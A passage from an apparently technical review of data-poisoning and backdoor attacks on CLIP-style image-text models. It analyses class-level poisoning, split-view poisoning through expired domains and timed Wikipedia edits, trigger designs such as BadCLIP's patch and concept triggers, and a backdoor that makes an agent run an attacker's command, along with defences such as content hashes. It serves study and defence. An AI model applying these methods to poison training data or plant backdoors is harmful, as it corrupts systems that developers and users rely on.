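This gap is never negative, so on average the false pairs can bring aeroplanes close behind the sheep but not past them. The training half of PASCAL has 125 aeroplane captions and the attacker adds 125 false pairs, so m/k is 1 if we ignore any aeroplanes among the Flickr photographs. If similarities are multiplied by 100, the most CLIP allows, the gap is 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007. Individual pictures vary by more than that, which would explain why an aeroplane comes first in some searches.

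The calculation assumes that all pictures of a class are interchangeable and that training reaches the best possible fit, which ten passes of fine-tuning may not achieve. It still shows why a poisoning rate of 0.08 percent can be misleading, because there are as many false pairs as true labelled aeroplane pairs.

### The hard case of redirecting words to people

Yang and colleagues repeated the class-level attack for every combination of PASCAL's 20 classes. It was less effective for most combinations than for sheep and aeroplanes, with an average MinRank of around 10 instead of 2. Attacks that redirected a class to "person" did markedly worse than the rest.

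People appear throughout the training images, including those labelled as something else. A photograph labelled "chair" shows several people sitting together, and one of its captions is "Two girls in pink and blue outfits." Others labelled "dining table", "potted plant" and "tvmonitor" have captions about a family at a restaurant, a bride and groom, and three young men in a classroom. The dataset therefore has many more true pairs about people than the labels suggest, so the same number of false pairs makes up a smaller share of the pairs about people.

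This makes m larger in the formula. If there were 100 true pairs about people for every false one, the ideal gap would be 0.01 × log 101, or about 0.046, nearly seven times as wide as for the aeroplanes. The difficulty of the attack depends on how often the target appears in the data, whatever its label.

Some of the failure of the "person" attacks may come from the scoring. If a sheep query returns the picture of the two girls on a chair, it counts as a miss because the picture is labeled "chair", even though it shows people. Yang and colleagues don't separate this effect from the competition between pairs, so the attacks are probably less difficult than they appear.

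In *MP-Nav*, Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks picked their classes and examples at random, so the many clean examples could dilute the false ones until the attack failed. They instead choose pairs of concepts that are already similar in meaning, and then examples that are likely to keep their effect during training. They report that this significantly strengthens two existing attacks, the class-to-class attack on image retrieval and ShadowCast, which targets models that generate text about pictures.

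Similar concepts need less movement in the embedding space, so the preference for them makes sense. The lay summary of *MP-Nav* gives the example of a model that confuses one medicine with another, a small error that could be dangerous and hard to spot. In other cases the similarity makes the error less harmful, since returning a goat for a sheep matters less than returning an aeroplane.

A later test suggests that the attack's success depends on how each poisoned example is made. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reproduced MP-Nav and measured a 94.3 percent success rate. When they weakened the link between the source and target concepts in each poisoned example, keeping the number of examples the same, the rate fell to 47 percent and then to 9 percent. However, they were fine-tuning a model that writes answers about images, which learns by predicting words rather than matching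 pairs, so the figures are little evidence of how well MP-Nav would work on CLIP.

### Which encoder moves

Training on any false pair can move the embedding of the caption, the picture or both. Yang and colleagues used two methods to try to find out which happens here.

First they embedded the test images and texts with a clean model and a poisoned one, and measured how far each embedding had moved by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). In their main comparison, image embeddings moved further than text embeddings on both datasets, so they concluded that the image encoder is probably more affected.

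The paper's repeated runs don't support this for Flickr-PASCAL. Over five runs, texts moved by 0.103 on average and images by 0.094, and the appendix reports that texts moved significantly more (p = 0.007). With only one caption per image, which gave both sides the same number of examples, the order reversed again, to 0.044 for texts and 0.047 for images. The difference in that test was clearer on COCO, at 0.047 for texts and 0.064 for images, but it comes from a single comparison.

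Two models fine-tuned separately will differ a little even if neither is poisoned, and Yang and colleagues give no distance between two clean models for comparison. The distances are also averages over the whole test set, while the attack targets two classes. So I would not conclude much from a difference of 0.003 or 0.009.

The second test is better, because it measures the attack itself. Yang and colleagues froze one encoder during fine-tuning, so that only the other could learn from the false pairs. These are the averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL, with standard deviations in brackets:

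| Encoders trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.8% (6.5) | 86.1% (3.9) | 95.8% (1.7) | 2.4 (0.4) |
| Image encoder only | 13.0% (0.7) | 83.4% (2.4) | 95.5% (1.7) | 2.8 (0.2) |
| Text encoder only | 25.1% (4.1) | 75.4% (2.9) | 88.3% (2.2) | 3.8 (0.2) |
| Neither | 0% (0) | 0.3% (0.4) | 1.9% (0.9) | 83.6 (20.2) |

Freezing either the image encoder or the text encoder and fine-tuning only the other gives a developer hardly any protection, because poisoning either one is enough for the attack to work.

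Training only the text encoder put an aeroplane first about twice as often as training only the image encoder, but the average rank was about one place worse. Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs, so they are probably real for this dataset and this pair of classes. Yang and colleagues ran the test only once on COCO. The average rank was again better when only the image encoder was trained, at 17.6 against 23.2, but the Hit@1 result is based on just eight queries against two, out of 250.

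One possible explanation is that changes to the text encoder move only some sheep sentences to the aeroplane pictures. These sentences then retrieve an aeroplane first, while the rest worsen the average. Changes to the image encoder would instead bring the aeroplane pictures closer to all sheep sentences, but they would have to compete with the real sheep pictures already there. Nobody has checked this explanation by looking at individual queries.

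In the bottom row, both encoders are frozen, so the model is the original CLIP and should give the same result every time. But its MinRank varied with a standard deviation of 20, and the separate single run gave 48 instead of 84. The test images or queries must have changed between runs, perhaps through a new random split of PASCAL. This variation doesn't cast doubt on the fall from 84 to 2, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between single runs.

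### How far the attack depends on the setup

Yang and colleagues also found that a poisoning rate of 0.03 percent, or about 50 false pairs, was enough to bring the average MinRank on Flickr-PASCAL down to 6. Two larger or finer-grained versions of CLIP were about as vulnerable as ViT-B/32. Cutting COCO to a half or a quarter of its size made no consistent difference when the poisoning rate stayed at 0.24 percent. The number of false pairs shrank along with the number of clean ones, so this fits the idea that the proportion of false pairs matters more than their number, at least over this range.

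Longer queries weakened the one-image attack slightly. When Yang and colleagues tripled the length of the sheep queries by repeating them, Hit@5 fell from 92 to 86 percent. They suggest that CLIP embeds long sentences less well. But people don't search with repeated text, and a long query that adds detail might behave differently.

The attack also worked when Yang and colleagues poisoned the model on one dataset and tested it on another. The poisoned data came from Visual Genome, a collection of about 94,000 images with short descriptions of the regions in them but no class labels. They found their sheep and aeroplane examples by searching the descriptions for a few keywords, and even counted goats as sheep. When they then searched the PASCAL test images, an aeroplane appeared in the first five results for 88 percent of sheep queries, compared with 86 percent when they had poisoned Flickr-PASCAL.

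So the attacker doesn't need carefully labelled examples, or examples from the collection that people will search. But both datasets consist of ordinary photographs with plain English descriptions, and Yang and colleagues claim transfer only between datasets with a similar distribution. It is an open question whether the association would transfer to drawings or medical scans.

### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

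Yang and colleagues got all their results by fine-tuning a model that could already recognise sheep and aeroplanes. This probably makes the attack faster, because false pairs influence training most once a model already fits the true ones. The attack worked after one or two passes through the data. Further fine-tuning on clean pairs soon removed the false association, and a filter for mismatched captions largely prevented it.

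A model trained from scratch has to learn the true and false meanings of "sheep" together, from far more data. At 400 million pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.08 percent would mean 320,000 false pairs, well beyond the 10,000 images that Carlini and Terzis took as their upper limit. If success depends on the ratio m/k, a lower rate might be enough for a target that seldom appears on the web, while a common one like "person" could require a higher rate.

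The from-scratch experiments by Carlini and Terzis, Huang and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues covered only single images or triggers. The threat model in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) is similar, covering one chosen test image and images carrying a patch. Success rates from these papers can't be used to estimate how well class-level poisoning works, because a model can learn one photograph or one repeated pattern without changing the meaning it has learned for a common word.

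Li and colleagues reran the class-level attack on COCO in 2026. The best defence they tried lowered the share of queries with a target in the first five results by 20.8 percentage points, so the undefended share must have been at least that high. This agrees well with the 21 percent that Yang and colleagues found. Li and colleagues list the attack under pre-training, but they say they follow the original attack configurations, and the original starts from a trained CLIP, so their result is best read as confirming the fine-tuning experiment.

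## How many poisoned pairs are needed and how they could enter a dataset

Carlini and Terzis installed their backdoor with 300 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent. If success depends on the rate, an attacker would need about 40,000 pairs in a dataset of 400 million and 500,000 in one of 5 billion. If it depends on the number of pairs, 300 would still be enough. The attack would then get easier as datasets grow, because a larger dataset covers more of the web and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

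### Tests on smaller datasets

Carlini and Terzis could not afford to train on more data, so they tested the effect of dataset size by training on smaller datasets. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor z-score stayed almost the same whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6 to 0.01 percent. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score was just as high for datasets of up to a million pairs but dropped at 2 and 3 million. At 3 million it was 2.5, about half the score with 300 poisoned pairs.

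These results could mean that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned pairs, however large the dataset, or that it needs a minimum poisoning rate. The 300 pairs always made up at least 0.01 percent of the data. The 75 pairs worked when they made up 0.0075 percent of a million pairs, but worked less well at about 0.004 percent of 2 million. A minimum rate of about 0.005 percent would fit all of these measurements. Telling the two explanations apart would require putting 300 poisoned pairs into a dataset of 10 million or more.

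The z-score is also only a proxy for wrong labels, and a model trained on 50,000 captions can hardly label anything correctly. Bansal and colleagues measured the labels directly. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, their attack succeeded about 99 percent of the time on datasets of 500,000 to 3 million pairs. But the poisoned pairs always made up at least 0.05 percent of the dataset, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right either. Their attack with 75 pairs succeeded when those pairs made up only 0.0025 percent of the dataset, so if there is a threshold, it depends on how the model is trained.

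### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

For backdoors, the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the dataset. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so the poisoned pairs don't compete with true pairs as they do in class-level poisoning. Adding clean data mainly lengthens the gaps between poisoned pairs, during which the model may partly forget what it learned from them.

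Clean data can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found with small models in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. When every training example contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the new behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. Clean examples without the trigger supply that contrast. In one test on a language model, training on poisoned examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers at about 7 percent, the same as before training. When only a fifth of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16 percent with the trigger present. Nobody has shown this in a contrastive model, and more clean pairs might add little contrast to a web dataset, which is already nearly all clean.

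### One photograph among 400 million pairs

The largest test so far concerns targeted poisoning. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder from scratch on LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million pairs. For each of ten photographs, they chose a wrong class and replaced the images in 1,000 existing pairs whose captions mentioned that class. The model assigned six of the ten photographs to the chosen wrong class. With so few targets, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

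| Targeted poisoning | Training pairs | False pairs per photograph | Rate per photograph | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman | 1 million | 50 | 0.005% | 15 of 16 photographs |
| Carlini and Terzis, CC3M | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% of 32 models |
| Carlini and Terzis, YFCC | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% of 32 models |
| Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 photographs |

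Fifteen false pairs in YFCC worked no better than 3 in CC3M, and a thousand in LAION-400M worked no better than 50 in a million. The number of false pairs is therefore not all that matters, and dilution probably protects a single photograph to some extent. One possible reason is that photographs of dogs resemble one another, so an encoder trained on more of them is more likely to place this one among them too.

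The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different encoders and training settings. The attack on LAION-400M also had to use captions already in the dataset, and a caption containing the word "apple" may describe a computer. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studied the choice of captions on YFCC, and its results suggest that quality matters. It reports 67 percent success for a baseline attack and around 80 percent when either of two methods improved the false captions. Success levelled off at 35 poisoned pairs per photograph. Carlini and colleagues did not try fewer than 1,000 pairs on LAION-400M, so a smaller number might have worked there too.

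### What language models add

Researchers have more cleanly separated the effects of the number and the proportion of poisoned samples in models trained only on text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

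The failure with 100 documents is the strongest evidence that the poisoned share of the training text doesn't determine whether an attack works. A hundred documents make up about 0.0014 percent of the smallest model's standard training text, nearly nine times the share that was enough for the largest model. Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of text for two of the model sizes and got the same result.

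However, the number depends on what the backdoor has to do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run the attacker's command on the user's computer, and it had to survive several later rounds of clean training. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, the agent ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, even with 32 tries per prompt. All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. The figure of 250 also shouldn't be used as an estimate for CLIP, which is trained differently.

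### Larger models and newer losses

Among small models, at least, larger ones are easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis found that models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did (z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4), and those with 30 million always did (z-scores from 5.1 to 5.9). The small models were also less accurate, so they may have lacked the capacity to learn a rare pattern. Hu and colleagues found the same trend in language models. With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned and an easier trigger, the attack succeeded on 13 percent of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52 percent at 1.7 billion, and 93 percent at 4 billion.

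Encoders in current use often have more than 30 million parameters. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports 100 percent success on four versions of CLIP, the largest being ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has about 300 million parameters, so size evidently doesn't protect a model. But the paper tested poisoning rates only on CIFAR-10, a small set of pictures in ten classes, and went no lower than 0.1 percent, ten times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor experiment. The results therefore don't show how many pairs an attacker would need in a web dataset.

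Some newer encoders also use a different loss. SigLIP, a family of models from Google, replaces CLIP's comparison across the whole batch with a separate yes-or-no question for each combination of image and caption: do these two belong together? For a pair with similarity s, the model's probability of "yes" is

$$
q = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s/\tau + b))}
$$

where b is a number the model learns. If the training data lists the two as a pair, the loss is −log q, and its slope with respect to s is −(1 − q)/τ. This is the same expression as in CLIP, with q in place of p. A false pair that the model considers unlikely therefore still gets a strong pull, so there is no obvious reason for SigLIP to resist poisoning. The number of pairs needed could still differ, because q doesn't depend on the other captions in the batch.

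No published experiment seems to have trained a SigLIP-style encoder on poisoned pairs, or poisoned a contrastive model trained from scratch on billions of pairs. Claims that either is vulnerable are therefore extrapolations.

### Links whose pictures change

An attacker can post captioned pictures online, but a data collector may never find them. Carlini and colleagues described a more reliable way to poison public datasets. Most large ones, such as CC3M, are lists of image links with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. The captions stay fixed, but whoever controls a linked address can change the picture it returns.

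Control of an address can change hands legally. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can register it, and people who download the dataset afterwards get the new owner's pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it see different images. They looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and later added three newer ones. These are the figures for five of them:

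| Dataset | Pairs | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| CC12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | not given |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

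At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01 percent of any of the datasets cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, forty times as many as each photograph needed in the experiment above. The attacker can't edit the captions, so they have to find domains whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues worked under this limit in their experiment, using only pairs from domains that were for sale and keeping the total price for all ten classes under $1,000. They swapped the images in their own copy of the data.

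New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for $1,000. Its creators had spent nearly a year collecting the links, long enough for some domains to lapse.

The attack affects only people who download the images after the change. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues registered six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. OpenAI never published the list of image addresses for its 400 million pairs, so an attacker could not have searched it for lapsed domains.

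Datasets that store their content can instead be poisoned just before the content is collected. Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles, and an editor who can predict when a page will be copied can make a false edit just beforehand. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could get into the snapshots of 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles, though this estimate ignores defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit. This mainly threatens language models.

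### What content hashes stop and what they cost

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a file. If the makers of a dataset publish each image's hash, a downloader can recompute it and discard any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, a standard hash for which nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. This check detects images substituted after the hashes were made, but not pairs that were already false when the makers collected them.

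Rejecting images that don't match their original hashes also discards a lot of good data, because websites change images for harmless reasons such as resizing or compression. Carlini and colleagues still had the original CC3M images from 2018 and compared them with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would lose two thirds of the dataset.

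COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to a picture because they describe roughly how it looks. But they offer little protection against an attacker who knows about them, because the attacker can alter a picture until its hash matches that of another picture.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B (more than 5 billion pairs) began to publish SHA-256 hashes of the images. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but most of the scripts used to download them ignored the hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to switch it on. The non-profit LAION kept hashes optional for its LAION-400M dataset because many users prefer the more accurate model they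 get without the check. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

It is less clear whether LAION's current release includes hashes that would reveal a replaced image. In August 2024, LAION (2024) replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B after removing 2,236 links to suspected child abuse material. According to Heise's *RE-LAION-5B*, each entry contains an image's address and a hash of the image file. LAION's *Questions, answered* mentions only links and metadata such as captions. The original LAION-5B came with hashes of the address and caption text, which, unlike a hash of the image file, don't change when somebody replaces the picture.

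Other dataset makers avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this with copyright-free pictures, and cites the risk that other people could change the links as one reason. Most web images are not free to copy, so lists of links remain common. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding one such dataset, Incidents1M, with software that rejects incomplete files and error pages disguised as images. Those checks would not catch an intact picture of the wrong thing.

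The paper's peer reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new security flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points are fair. The weakness is simple and has a known remedy, but the remedy discards enough data that many people don't use it.

### Has anyone done it?

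Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks of this kind and found none. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one such case by comparing how the images looked. The buyer traded in domain names and returned an advertisement for every image. Exact hashes flagged two more domains, but their owners hadn't changed and the images had only been re-encoded.

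LAION-400M was harder to check because its makers had kept only the CLIP embeddings of the original images. By August 2022, 183 million of its images had changed at least slightly. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious. They could have missed a small attack or pairs that were false from the start, and their search does not cover the years since 2022. The repeated birthday-cake pictures in CC3M, which Huang and colleagues describe as a backdoor, appear to be an accident.

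### Who might want to

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis knew of no security-critical system that relied on these models, so an attacker had little to gain. Developers later began using the models as filters, which gave attackers more of a motive. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a safety filter that blocks pictures whose CLIP embeddings are close to those of certain unsafe concepts. In the LAION-400M experiment, Carlini and colleagues also tried to get ten harmless pictures blocked, again with 1,000 false pairs each, and succeeded with nine. An attacker could use this method to suppress a rival's advertisement or a political image. Criminals already buy lapsed domains to spread malware and steal data, so they would need to learn little to poison a dataset this way.

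Artists have a different motive. They want to deter companies from training on their work without permission. Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong association. Artists poison only their own pictures, so a company that does not train on them is unaffected.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on activists who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data, and warns of collateral damage. The experiments on contrastive models offer little evidence that this would work, because those attacks left ordinary accuracy intact. Making a model worse at everything would take far more false data, especially if the activists don't coordinate.

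## Poisoned pairs whose images and captions appear to match

In most of the poisoned pairs described so far, the caption clearly doesn't match the image, such as a photograph of a dog captioned as a game of basketball. Anyone who saw the pair would notice the mismatch, and software can check for it by comparing each image with its caption, so attackers have a reason to make the two appear to match.

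Poisoning can work without a visible mismatch between image and caption. Li and colleagues reproduced five attacks designed to keep each pair plausible, and scored the pairs with CLIPScore, which uses a pretrained CLIP model to measure how similar an image and its caption are. For four of the attacks, the typical poisoned pair scored about the same as the typical clean pair, yet the attacks succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time. Two of those four attacks were aimed at models that match images with text, and the other two at models that write text about images.

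### Four kinds of poisoned pair

The usual kind has a mismatched caption, with or without a trigger pasted onto the picture.

A clean-label pair has a caption that correctly describes its image, so a person who checked the pair would find nothing wrong with it. The name comes from image classification, where an attacker poisons the training images but leaves their correct labels in place.

An attacker can also subtly alter an image's pixels until an encoder places it near images or texts of another class, though people see little or no change. The attacker can instead leave the image unchanged and write a caption that reads naturally.

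Clean-label attacks usually alter the picture too, because a true caption on an unaltered picture teaches the model nothing false. For example, an attacker might alter a correctly captioned photograph of an aeroplane so that it still looks like an aeroplane to a person, but an encoder places it among pictures of sheep. Training then pulls an embedding typical of sheep towards the aeroplane caption, and the embeddings of real sheep pictures may move the same way. A model trained from scratch has no finished encoder to design the alteration against, so the attacker has to design it on another model and hope that it also works on the target.

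The evidence for clean-label attacks on contrastive models is mixed and indirect. In Li and colleagues' tests, ShadowCast, which keeps each picture consistent with its text, succeeded 97 percent of the time. CBV, a clean-label backdoor from 2026, succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time before they applied any defence. Both attacks target models that write text about images, so neither result shows how well poisoning a contrastive model with true captions would work.

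### A trigger that already resembles its target

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) kept the mismatched captions and changed the trigger. The researchers put real captions about bananas on pictures of other things and added a small patch to each picture. They had used an existing CLIP model to design the patch so that any picture carrying it already had an embedding close to those of banana descriptions and real banana photographs. For a third of the chosen pictures, the clean model already ranked "banana" second. The model therefore has less to learn than with an arbitrary patch, and its weights change less.

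They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, of which 1,500 (0.3 percent) were poisoned. The patch then triggered the backdoor on 98.8 percent of test images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 59.7 to 58.6 percent. An ordinary patch reached 96.3 percent in the same experiment, so the special design hardly improves the attack on an undefended model. Its main advantage is that the backdoor survives later attempts to repair the model.

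Some of that 98.8 percent may not come from poisoning. A patch designed to look like a banana to a clean CLIP model could fool that model without poisoning, which would be an evasion attack. The main results don't report the same patch's success rate on the unpoisoned model, so they don't separate the two effects.

It is also unclear how well these pairs pass as matched. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, a CLIPScore filter removed 98 percent of them, but in the test of plausible attacks described above, CLIPScore detected only 2 percent. The results are hard to reconcile unless the two tests used different captions.

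A second paper from 2024, by Jiawang Bai and colleagues, is also called *BadCLIP*. Its attack targets prompt learning, a later stage in which a developer adapts CLIP by training the prompts given to it. The shared name makes comparison tables easy to misread. The "BadCLIP" results in *C^2 ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) are for Bai's attack, while Li and colleagues use the name for the attack with the banana patch.

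### Fluent captions for the wrong picture

*ToxicTextCLIP* changes only the text. Captions that an attacker reuses from a dataset often describe the target class along with surroundings that may suggest something else. For example, "A boat on a trailer outside a garage" has as much to do with cars as with boats. The attack therefore selects captions whose other words also fit the target class. Because such captions are scarce, it also uses a text generator to write more like them. In a collection of a million pairs, more than half of ImageNet's classes had too few captions to supply even 30 poisoned pairs.

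The test used 24 photographs, each assigned a randomly chosen wrong class and 35 false captions. The models were trained from scratch on a million pairs. On CC3M, reused captions caused the model to misclassify 15 of the 24 photographs, and the improved captions caused it to misclassify 23. On YFCC, the improved captions caused 22 misclassifications. The sample is small, but the rise from 15 to 23 is unlikely to be due to chance.

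The generated captions read better than the original web text. Their perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, was 409, compared with 755 for the original. However, they describe the target class rather than the image they are paired with, so anyone who looked at both would see a mismatch. Li and colleagues' CLIPScore filter removed 94 percent of the pairs.

The same method can plant a backdoor whose trigger is in the text. The poisoned pairs combine pictures of boats with captions about other things, and each caption has a trigger word or sentence added. After training on CC3M, adding the trigger word to a query made a boat the top result 93 percent of the time, and the trigger sentence did so 99 percent of the time. When the captions were chosen at random, the rates were 72 and 64 percent. *ToxicTextCLIP* argues that text makes a durable trigger because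 websites crop and compress pictures but usually leave captions intact. But someone has to put the trigger into the query, so ordinary users would rarely set it off.

### Ordinary things as triggers

*C^2 ATTACK*, mentioned earlier under its other title, *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion*, uses a concept that some pictures already contain, such as water, as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't alter any pictures. Software scores how strongly each training picture shows the concept, and the attacker gives the highest-scoring 1 percent a new label, such as "boat". The model then tends to label any picture with a lot of water "boat", including one of a duck on a pond. The new labels are false, so this is not a clean-label attack, but they can look reasonable because boats are usually on water.

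Hu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers built from CLIP's image encoder, which they fine-tuned on labelled pictures without captions. The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, about 94 to 96 percent on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, and 90 to 94 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to three percentage points.

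The perfect scores on CIFAR-10 need careful interpretation because the target class, "airplane", was also one of the trigger concepts. The dataset has 5,000 training pictures of aeroplanes, so the 500 pictures that score highest for this concept probably show aeroplanes already, and relabelling them changes almost nothing. Unless the test left out real aeroplanes, a "success" for this concept may just be a correct answer. The experiment on four versions of CLIP used the same target and concept, so it is weak evidence that all four are vulnerable.

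Other trigger concepts included "oven", although CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so the software probably detected something other than ovens in those pictures. The backdoor may then depend on a feature that no person would recognise as the named concept, which would make it hard to spot but also hard for an attacker to use on purpose.

The results on the larger datasets avoid the most obvious of these problems but share another. The attacker relabels every picture in which the concept is strongest, so no correctly labelled examples of that strength remain to contradict the false ones. Someone who can only add pairs to a web dataset can't relabel the existing ones. Water, unlike a planted patch, appears in many clean pictures, nearly all with captions that don't call it a boat. The false pairs would have to compete with all of these, as in class-level poisoning, so poisoning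 a common concept could require a very large number of false pairs.

### A caption that is half true

*BadCLIP++*, the 2026 successor to the banana-patch attack, keeps the original caption and inserts a short phrase naming the target. A caption about a dog on a beach would also mention a banana, for example. The image still shows most of what the caption describes, so the caption looks slightly careless rather than false. Li and colleagues' CLIPScore filter removed only 26 percent of these pairs.

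The trigger is also meant to look natural by resembling a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. In a test with physical triggers, it worked 65 percent of the time, while none of the five other patches tested exceeded 18 percent and the original *BadCLIP* patch never worked. The digital version of the trigger worked nearly every time, so printing and photographing it reduced the attack's success rate by about a third.

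### Access to the data and control of training

Success rates for these attacks are hard to compare, because some of the attackers control the training and others only the data.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Does the text fit the picture? | Attacker's control | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadCLIP* | Adds a trigger, replaces the caption | No | Training, though altered data should be enough | 98.8% |
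| *ToxicTextCLIP* | Replaces the caption | No, but it reads naturally | Data only | 95.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Replaces the label | Sometimes nearly | Training | 90–100% |
| *BadCLIP++* | Adds a trigger, inserts a phrase in the caption | Partly | Data only | 98.9% |
| *BadCLIP++* | As above, and alters the training | Partly | Training | 99.99% |

The figure for *ToxicTextCLIP* is the share of chosen photographs that the model misread. The others are shares of test pictures containing the trigger.

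The original *BadCLIP* assumes that the attacker trains the model and releases it. But the training is ordinary, so the attacker could instead publish the poisoned dataset and wait for others to train on it. *BadCLIP++* tests the two situations separately. Controlling the training raised the attack's success rate by only one percentage point, from 98.9 percent, which left little room for improvement. Control matters more after the attack, because it helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning on clean data.

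Even the attacker with access only to data has an advantage in these experiments, because they designed the trigger on the same public CLIP model that the victim then fine-tuned. When the victim instead used a different model and trained it normally, *BadCLIP++* reports success rates of 99 percent on another version of CLIP and between 77 and 86 percent on three models with other designs, measured with a classifier trained on top. So the trigger carries over fairly well, at least between models that have already learned to match pictures with text.

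*ToxicTextCLIP* tests the setting closest to that of someone posting captions on the web. The attacker uses a public CLIP model to choose the captions' wording, but the victim trains a model from scratch with a different image encoder. However, the experiments assume that the victim collects every planted pair.

### What plausibility costs the attacker

Judging by the loss function, a model should learn a false association less strongly from a natural-looking pair, because training pulls hardest on pairs that the model matches badly. In the earlier example, the dog photograph had a similarity of 0.1 to its false caption about basketball and was pulled towards it with a strength of 13.5. If the caption mentioned both the dog and the basketball, the similarity might be 0.25. With the rest of the batch unchanged, the caption would get a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.05, and the pull would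 weaken to 9.6. Some of that pull would also be towards "dog", which is true and does not help the attacker.

*BadCLIP++* reported an attack success rate of 98.8 percent when replacing the whole caption with one about bananas. The rate fell to 63.2 percent when inserting a phrase about bananas into the original caption, with the same method otherwise. One likely reason is that the model can mostly match the image to the caption using the caption's true part, so it has less need to learn what the trigger means.

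The attacker can recover most of this loss. A better-designed trigger raised the success rate to 91.8 percent, and choosing pictures whose captions were already closer to the target raised it to 98.9 percent. The attacker had no control over training in either case. The attack therefore still succeeded with half-true captions, though it required extra work with a good encoder.

Natural wording had the opposite effect in *ToxicTextCLIP*, where more fluent captions were more successful. Those captions agree better with the target class, so they support the association the attacker wants to teach. In *BadCLIP++*, the caption still agrees with the real contents of the picture after the phrases are inserted, and this competes with the false association. A trigger that an encoder already represents as similar to the target works like the fluent captions, because it makes the pair seem better matched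 and leaves the model less to learn.

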